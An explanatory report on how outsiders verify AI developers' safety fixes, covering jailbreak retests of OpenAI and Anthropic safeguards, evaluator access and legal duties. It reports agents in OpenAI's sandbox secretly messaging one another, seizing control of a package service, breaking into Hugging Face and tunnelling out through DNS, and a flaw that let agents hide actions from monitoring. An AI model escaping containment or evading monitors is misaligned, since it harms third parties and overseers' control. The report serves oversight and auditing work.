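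Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, is less pessimistic about evaluations. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. If so, deliberate concealment may be rare for now, though a model without such goals can still behave differently when there are signs of a test.

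### Government retests in 2025

AISI and CAISI have both gone through several rounds of testing with developers. In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again, and this process continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week.

OpenAI gave AISI access that ordinary users don't have, including prototypes of the safeguards, models with some of their restrictions removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its system from banning AISI's accounts. With this help, AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI responded to some reports by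 changing the software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or trained its filters.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. The changes made universal jailbreaks harder to find, but AISI could still find one. OpenAI's description gives no failure rates from before and after the changes.

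Both governments worked with Anthropic to test several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness, not just the testers' attack. Redesign is the right response to a flaw with a deeper cause, but it makes the next round of testing more important because it can introduce new weaknesses.

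In its post, Anthropic described one group of weaknesses as patched. For the universal jailbreak from the automated system, it said only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, and it did not report a completed fix.

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent led to a much faster repair. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but its account does not mention a second test by CAISI. A fix that quick may well be sound, since a few lines of code can sometimes close a software flaw. To verify the fix, someone would still need to repeat the attack several times, because it worked only half the time, and then try close variants.

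Both governments publicly supported these accounts. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies, and UK AISI directs readers to the companies' posts. The companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the improvements, but readers still depend on the companies for the details.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's attempts to isolate its own agents in 2026 are a harder case because failures continued after several rounds of fixes. The company runs many training tasks and tests in a "sandbox", a computer environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents in the sandbox could use an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet.

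By late May, agents had misused the service to leave messages for one another and to access the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a security tool flagged related activity during a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

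On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed a shared password from new tasks, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw and set up a new way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

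At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood also investigated the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The restart on 7 July amounted to an internal decision that the problem was under control. A repeat of the June attack before the restart would probably have failed, because OpenAI had blocked that route. But the larger problem remained, because capable agents were looking for a way out and could still use a service connected to the internet. The people handling the incident also lacked some of the evidence of what had caused the break-in. They did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, although another team had seen some of them in May.

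OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the attack. There is no reason to doubt this. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws that an ordinary test for known weaknesses would not have found.

### What OpenAI had claimed by August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and described new monitoring rules. The monitoring system would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would have to pause the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

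The technical report of 26 August lists many more measures under the heading "Changes made", but the items often describe unfinished work. OpenAI "is narrowing or removing" outbound connections, and it "is developing" tools to halt tests quickly. The company also said that some research was resuming under the new controls while other work still needed upgrades. OpenAI had therefore not reported a complete fix, although the headings alone could suggest that it had.

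Some claims were firmer. The report says that technical controls prohibit high-risk or untrusted tasks from accessing the internet directly or indirectly, and that such tasks can use only a stored copy of any web material they need. OpenAI also said it now required monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests.

OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, had it been running in July. But for its review of the incident, the company had improved its monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate partly tests the system on the same cases used to improve it.

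### The September run

On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. The network controls blocked its direct attempt, but they had a gap in their filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, and the agent sent its questions through that gap. It received an answer to a test question and then sent 18 more. The incident was much smaller than the one in July, but it disproved the claim that the run was isolated.

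| Safeguard | What OpenAI had reported in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Controls keep high-risk tasks off the internet, and work on other connections continues. | The agent reached an outside chatbot. |
| Alerts | The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes. | An alert came within 15 minutes. |
| Decision to pause | After the most severe alerts, staff should pause within 30 minutes unless the alarm is false. | Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. |
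| Automatic shutdown | OpenAI is working on it. | The run did not stop automatically as expected. |

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the time of the alert, and Business Standard quotes OpenAI's own report on the events that followed. According to that report, the automatic shutdown failed, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop the run.

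Before the incident, OpenAI had a safety case for this work, a structured argument that it was safe enough to proceed. OpenAI assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The alert is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay of July's events is, because this incident was new. But detecting an escape doesn't end it, and the two and a half hours would matter more if an agent were doing damage rather than asking a chatbot for clues.

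OpenAI also says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly. A report that the penalty was in place would therefore have been true, even though the penalty did not prevent the behaviour.

This does not show that OpenAI's August statements were false. That depends on whether the September run belonged to the high-risk tasks that the firm claim covered, and on whether the gap already existed on 26 August or came from a later change. An assessor could answer both questions from OpenAI's records. If the claim covered the run and the gap already existed, the safeguard covered less than OpenAI reported, like a software patch that protects the upload page but not the email route. Even then, an honest mistake would explain the error, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of the gap.

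It is also unclear whether staff broke the 30-minute rule. The rule applied to the most severe alerts, and an assessor would need to know how the company had classified this one.

### The repairs since September

OpenAI paused training and other tool-based work with its most capable models, saying the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. It then added blocking controls at two independent layers. It says either layer alone would have prevented the escape. An assessor could check that claim by repeating the escape attempt twice, each time with a different layer switched off.

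OpenAI also built offline training environments and had its own agents attack them (OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*). The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

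This was a far more demanding test than repeating the September attempt, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that its new defences failed parts of it. The company was also careful to claim only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitoring. Difficult routes may still exist, as may easy ones that the monitoring would catch. Finding flaws also doesn't show that later repairs work, so the agents would have to attack the repaired environment again to test them.

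One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the cause since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem, but no new release followed at the time. Anyone using the released version therefore still had the flaw months later.

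On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's statement covered only those vulnerabilities, so any other weaknesses may remain unfixed.

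Outsiders had found a flaw and the developer had reported a fix, but nobody outside the developer had repeated the test, whereas AISI did so with OpenAI in 2025. Any retest should start with the flaw that could hide agents' actions, because monitoring was the safeguard that worked on 20 September. An agent whose actions monitoring did not record could have continued until someone noticed the effects elsewhere.

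## What outside evaluators of AI developers can see and publish

METR and Redwood found the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems because the company gave them access to those systems. An evaluator can confirm only what the developer gives it enough access to check. The developer also decides which findings the evaluator can publish, which limits what the public learns.

### From the public product to the training run

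The invented AI company from earlier sections added a filter to stop its chatbot from explaining how to disable a chemical plant's safety systems. If an evaluator with an ordinary account gets one dangerous answer past the filter, that proves the filter sometimes fails. If nothing gets through, the evaluator can't tell whether the filter blocked the requests or the model refused them. The company's systems may also ban the account halfway through the test.

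An evaluator given versions of the model with the safeguards switched off can test the filter and the refusal training separately, and measure how much harm the model could do if both failed. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary for estimating the worst case. The results apply only to the versions the evaluator received, which may differ from the one customers use.

Internal documents show how the company designed the filter, how it tested it and which problems it decided to accept. An evaluator can compare the full test results with the published ones to find out whether the company left out bad results. But documents can't show whether staff follow them, which is one reason to interview employees. An engineer might mention that the phone app crashed last month and that someone turned the filter off for a week to get it working. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety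 research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

Logs can show which products the filter ran on and on which days. Similarly, OpenAI's configuration records could show when the gap that an agent used on 20 September had first appeared, which later testing could not.

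Training records can show whether a fix addresses the cause of bad behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect "scheming", in which a model secretly works towards goals its developers did not intend. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks it trained on, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, a model rewarded in training for hiding a forbidden shortcut might also hide it from a later test, but the training records would still show the reward. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

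### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for describing how far an audit went. Each level includes the access of the level below.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
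| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The system with all safeguards removed, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
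| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, and sites they can visit unannounced | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The authors considered only level 1 achievable at the time, and called it the peak of current practice. They thought level 2 could be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought the top two levels might follow in early and late 2027, but these dates are much less certain and depend on large investments. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The costs are rough estimates. Some authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo.

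For completion reports, the important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 auditor can catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and policies that staff ignore, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A developer that reported a fix to all its training runs but kept one run off the list would probably pass a level 2 audit.

A passed audit can be misleading even when the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model with broader permissions. The missing forty-first substation is the same problem, but AI developers create and modify systems far more often than utilities build substations.

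### Checking the developer's work or doing new work

How much an evaluator's involvement proves also depends on the evaluator's role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three functions. In "confirmation", the evaluator checks the developer's own assessment by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In a "robustness" assessment, the evaluator chooses different methods, including new attacks. In "supplementation", the evaluator provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

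If the company with the chemical-plant filter says it fixed the filter "with outside experts", those experts could have done any of three things. An expert who repeats the company's 200 test requests can find mistakes in how the company ran or scored them. An expert who writes new requests can test whether the filter blocks anything beyond those 200. A chemist the company hired to help write the original requests has not checked the claim.

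To confirm a developer's result by repeating the test, an evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact instructions and the scoring rules. Even then, the model's randomness will change the results somewhat. Reviewing the method on paper takes fewer resources, but as the Forum acknowledges, it can't catch errors in how the developer ran the test.

The Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find a problem. The difference matters most after an embarrassing failure, when a developer has the strongest reason to keep the scope narrow.

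An evaluator also needs a claim precise enough to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in one another's policies.

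The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. Choosing and weighting the criteria also involves judgment. The scores are less useful for verification than the finding that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. No level of access would let an evaluator show that a company broke a promise worded this way. Seven of the twelve policies also scored zero for internal audit, so an outside evaluator may find no independent check inside the company to build on.

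### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments show what an outsider can add when given access to some of the evidence behind them. The series began with a pilot in October 2025, and three reviews in 2026 followed a similar pattern, in which METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about the level of risk but disputed part of the argument for it.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that the model takes against its developer's wishes. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, which it thought might be unreliable if the model could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests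 had missed, and suspected that there was more.

The May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. According to METR (2026), the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

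In both reviews, METR also gave weight to what had happened since the model's release. Customers had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and nobody had reported it automating an important area of research. This is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it doesn't exist for models that haven't been released yet or that a company uses only internally. Outsiders most need a reliable safety argument for those models.

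METR published reviews of both the original and the revised version of each report and told readers to rely on the review of the original. If an evaluator published only its review of the revised version, a developer could correct its argument after seeing the criticism, and the public would see only a sound report and a favourable review. The same practice would suit completion reports generally.

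In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it, and Anthropic and METR did not fully agree on that after looking at much of the same data.

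Besides reviewing arguments, METR has done some testing of safeguards. One staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and containing its agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that attacks by outsiders are well worth the effort, at least while few have tried.

The most important outside review of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Such records are much better evidence than a company's summary, because investigators can look for events that the summary leaves out. But the investigation covered only the week of 7 to 13 July. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings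 in May and June, which bear on how well the company handled its earlier fixes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the attack, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of likely evaluators such as METR and Transluce.

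They set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with no other significant business with the developer. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them reveal where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

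Agreeing on terms took some time. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and internal system access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

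Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The evaluators don't normally get access to the models' technical design because they may also work with competitors, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share that information when an important question depends on it. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

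This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked it, so readers need to know the evaluator's tier as well as its name.

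OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations with separate tasks:

- Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A second assessment, of the monitoring system, is planned.
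- Transluce examines OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training.

The assessors can see material including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

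| | Open letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | That of senior internal risk assessors | Similar to internal risk assessors, without model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Free conversation with approved staff only |
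| Editorial control | Evaluator has full control, apart from time-limited redactions for specific reasons | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Findings and evidence | Findings, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, but claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

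Both evaluators can publicly explain how redactions affect their work. This right is valuable because if a company removes the evidence for a finding, the evaluator can at least warn readers that the remaining text is not the full case.

The rule on conversations is the most troublesome part of Apollo's terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore an alert. Apollo can report this if it confirms the pattern in the logs. If the logs don't record what staff did, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, since one employee may be mistaken and a false accusation is hard to withdraw. But an investigator would normally weigh such testimony and report it with suitable caution, not let the organisation it concerns decide whether it is reported.

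OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. That conclusion seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages would find the job difficult.

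He also doubts that Goodfire is acting as an outside assessor. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to supplementation than to a check. It may well make the models safer, but it should not count as independent verification.

### Apollo's four claims

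Apollo's assessment is unusually clear about what it is trying to establish. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims about "subversion", a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

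Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo can check the claim about training by looking for tasks in which a model earned a reward by deceiving the system that scored it. It can check the claim about tests by trying to provoke subversion, although a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Records of internal use avoid that problem because they come from real work.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a log with no attempts in it is reassuring only if an attempt would have been recorded. If monitoring catches 60% of attempts, independently of one another, an empty log almost rules out ten attempts, but a single attempt would go unrecorded 40% of the time. The flaw that METR and Redwood found earlier in the year would make an empty log even weaker evidence, because one agent could have kept a whole series of actions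 out of it. Apollo should therefore plant imitation attempts, without warning the people who watch the alerts, and count how many they catch.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. If the work takes the full four months, the last results will not be ready before about March 2027. By then OpenAI will probably have newer models, so the results about its training and monitoring methods may stay relevant the longest.

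### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is of little use to evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company cited contact with outside evaluators as the reason.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside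 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that the alleged violation was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

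Outsiders can't determine who is right. The two accounts may overlap, because an employee could think a document was part of his work with METR while the company considered it off limits. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four organisations it signed up in November. However, the rule about approved employees now restricts more tightly how staff can speak to at least one evaluator.

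Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Developers could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may share without asking, and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. The list would also protect the company's secrets better than leaving each engineer to guess. METR proposed in October that developers permit private interviews with staff. This would help further because managers would not know who had said what.

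### The first results from deep access

The most detailed result so far comes from Anthropic, though it isn't about a safety fix. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It still gives an early look at what deep access can and can't achieve.

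The team saw test results for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate also depends on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

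Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. Someone with only the public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees had answered with little thought and because individual speed differs from the company's overall speed.

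But readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment on what the missing evidence means. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

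METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The assessment matched level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' scale in length and interviews, but not fully in access. The embedded team should come closer to level 2 but would not reach level 3, at which auditors may examine anything they consider relevant.

### Objections to deep access

Leaks are the most obvious danger. An evaluator who knows how a developer's monitoring works could help an attacker, even just by losing a laptop. A thief has already used one of METR's keys to a developer's models. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. The precautions they take can work here too. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and computers, and different members of a team can see different parts. These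 measures also make the evaluator more dependent on the developer, which can see which files the team opens.

The dispute over trade secrets is harder to resolve, because the same fact may be valuable to a competitor and essential to judging a risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what speeds up Anthropic's research would give others "a roadmap" and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publication, but another evaluator or a regulator could still read the full version under the same duty of confidentiality and publish only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

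Details of an unrepaired weakness should also stay secret for a time. Once the developer has fixed the weakness and someone has repeated the test, most of the reason for secrecy disappears. A developer that wants to keep a repaired weakness secret for years should have to explain why.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He is right that six people can't check everything, but they don't have to if they choose what to check and draw part of the sample at random, as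 grid auditors do. They would be much more useful picking 50 reported fixes from the full list and testing them than reading whatever the developer sends.

A favourable report may also reassure people about things the evaluator never examined. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and the agent that reached the internet on 20 September shows how much can depend on a particular run's settings. The open letter's signatories acknowledge this danger and describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to other oversight. Evaluators can help by stating on the first page which systems they did not examine, but they have less control over a press release that mentions their name and leaves out those limits.

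### What secure hardware can prove

Technology may resolve some of the conflict between secrecy and verification. Some processors can run a program in a "secure enclave", a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its model into the enclave and the evaluator loads its test. The processor calculates a fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character, and then runs the test. It uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement of the fingerprints and the result, and anyone can check the signature.

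The developer doesn't have to hand over its model, and the evaluator doesn't have to reveal its questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The method would suit retests especially well because an evaluator could run the same secret test before and after a fix, and the signed statements would prove that the model had changed but the test had not.

Hardware checks of this kind are still experimental for large models. Brundage and colleagues mention trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. They list these checks among the requirements for level 4, a level they consider infeasible today.

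The proof shows only that a certain test ran on a certain model and produced a certain result. It doesn't show that customers use that model, unless someone also compares its fingerprint with that of the model in the live product. It also doesn't cover filters and monitoring that run outside the enclave. Most importantly, it doesn't show that the test was a good one. If the AI company's filter blocks all 200 requests because they are worded almost exactly like the ones it was trained on, the signature will be valid, but the filter may still fail on requests that are worded differently.

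## Legal duties and the cost of a false report

People, rather than chips, sign most completion reports, so the signers' honesty depends partly on the consequences they would face for a false report. In the United States, many allegations that government contractors misreported their security have come to light through the False Claims Act, the law behind the LOGZONE and MORSE settlements.

### How the False Claims Act works

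Liability under the U.S. Code's *False claims* starts with a claim, defined as a request for money or property made to a federal official or to a contractor spending federal money on the government's behalf. A small supplier's invoice to a large defence company can therefore count. An AI developer that falsely tells the public it has repaired a filter has not made a claim in this sense, but it may have made one if it bills the Defense Department under a contract that requires the filter.

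The claim must also be false or fraudulent, which is harder to see when an invoice for managing a warehouse doesn't mention passwords. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an omission if it makes specific statements about what it supplied but doesn't disclose that it broke an important legal or contractual requirement.

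The company must have acted "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Suppose the invented utility were a federal contractor. The project manager who reported 40 finished substations knew that two were unfinished. A director who signed the report without asking anyone might have been reckless. A technician misled by a faulty scanner probably wouldn't have acted knowingly.

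The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence whether the government pays. The Court called this standard "demanding". According to Manatt's *False Claims Act* (2016), if the government pays in full despite knowing that a contractor violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency that knowingly tolerates missing protections may therefore weaken its own case later. The pause in outside certification of defence contractors helps an accused contractor less, because the 110 security requirements still apply.

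A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation. A court can reduce the damages to twice the loss if the company cooperates fully and hands over everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation. It must do so before any proceedings begin and before it learns of an investigation.

### Why insiders come forward

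The law also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. Under *§ 3730* of the U.S. Code, the whistleblower gives the government the evidence and files a complaint that stays sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it doesn't, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25% to 30%.

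A court can reduce a whistleblower's share if they planned the violation, and a whistleblower convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing. An employer that retaliates must give the employee their job back and pay double their lost wages. This protection also covers contractors and agents, who are often the people hired to test a system or install a fix.

These incentives matter because insiders can see things that outsiders can't. By early November 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter had counted 17 settlements under a Justice Department initiative on false cybersecurity claims, and whistleblowers had started 11 of the cases (*DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution*, 2026). Many of them had worked in security or information technology at the companies they reported. The government might have found some of the cases without them, as it did with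 LOGZONE, but its own assessors reach few contractors.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled the arrangement unconstitutional because whistleblowers who sue for the government are officers of the United States who were not properly appointed. An appeals court reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026 but left two other constitutional arguments for the lower court to decide, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026). Four other appeals courts agree on the appointments question, but similar challenges are pending in another circuit, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026). If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still sue, but insiders would have less reason to tell it what they know.

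### Three settlements in autumn 2026

Within eleven weeks, three groups of companies agreed to pay about $20 million in total to settle allegations about their security:

| | Honeywell Aerospace | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
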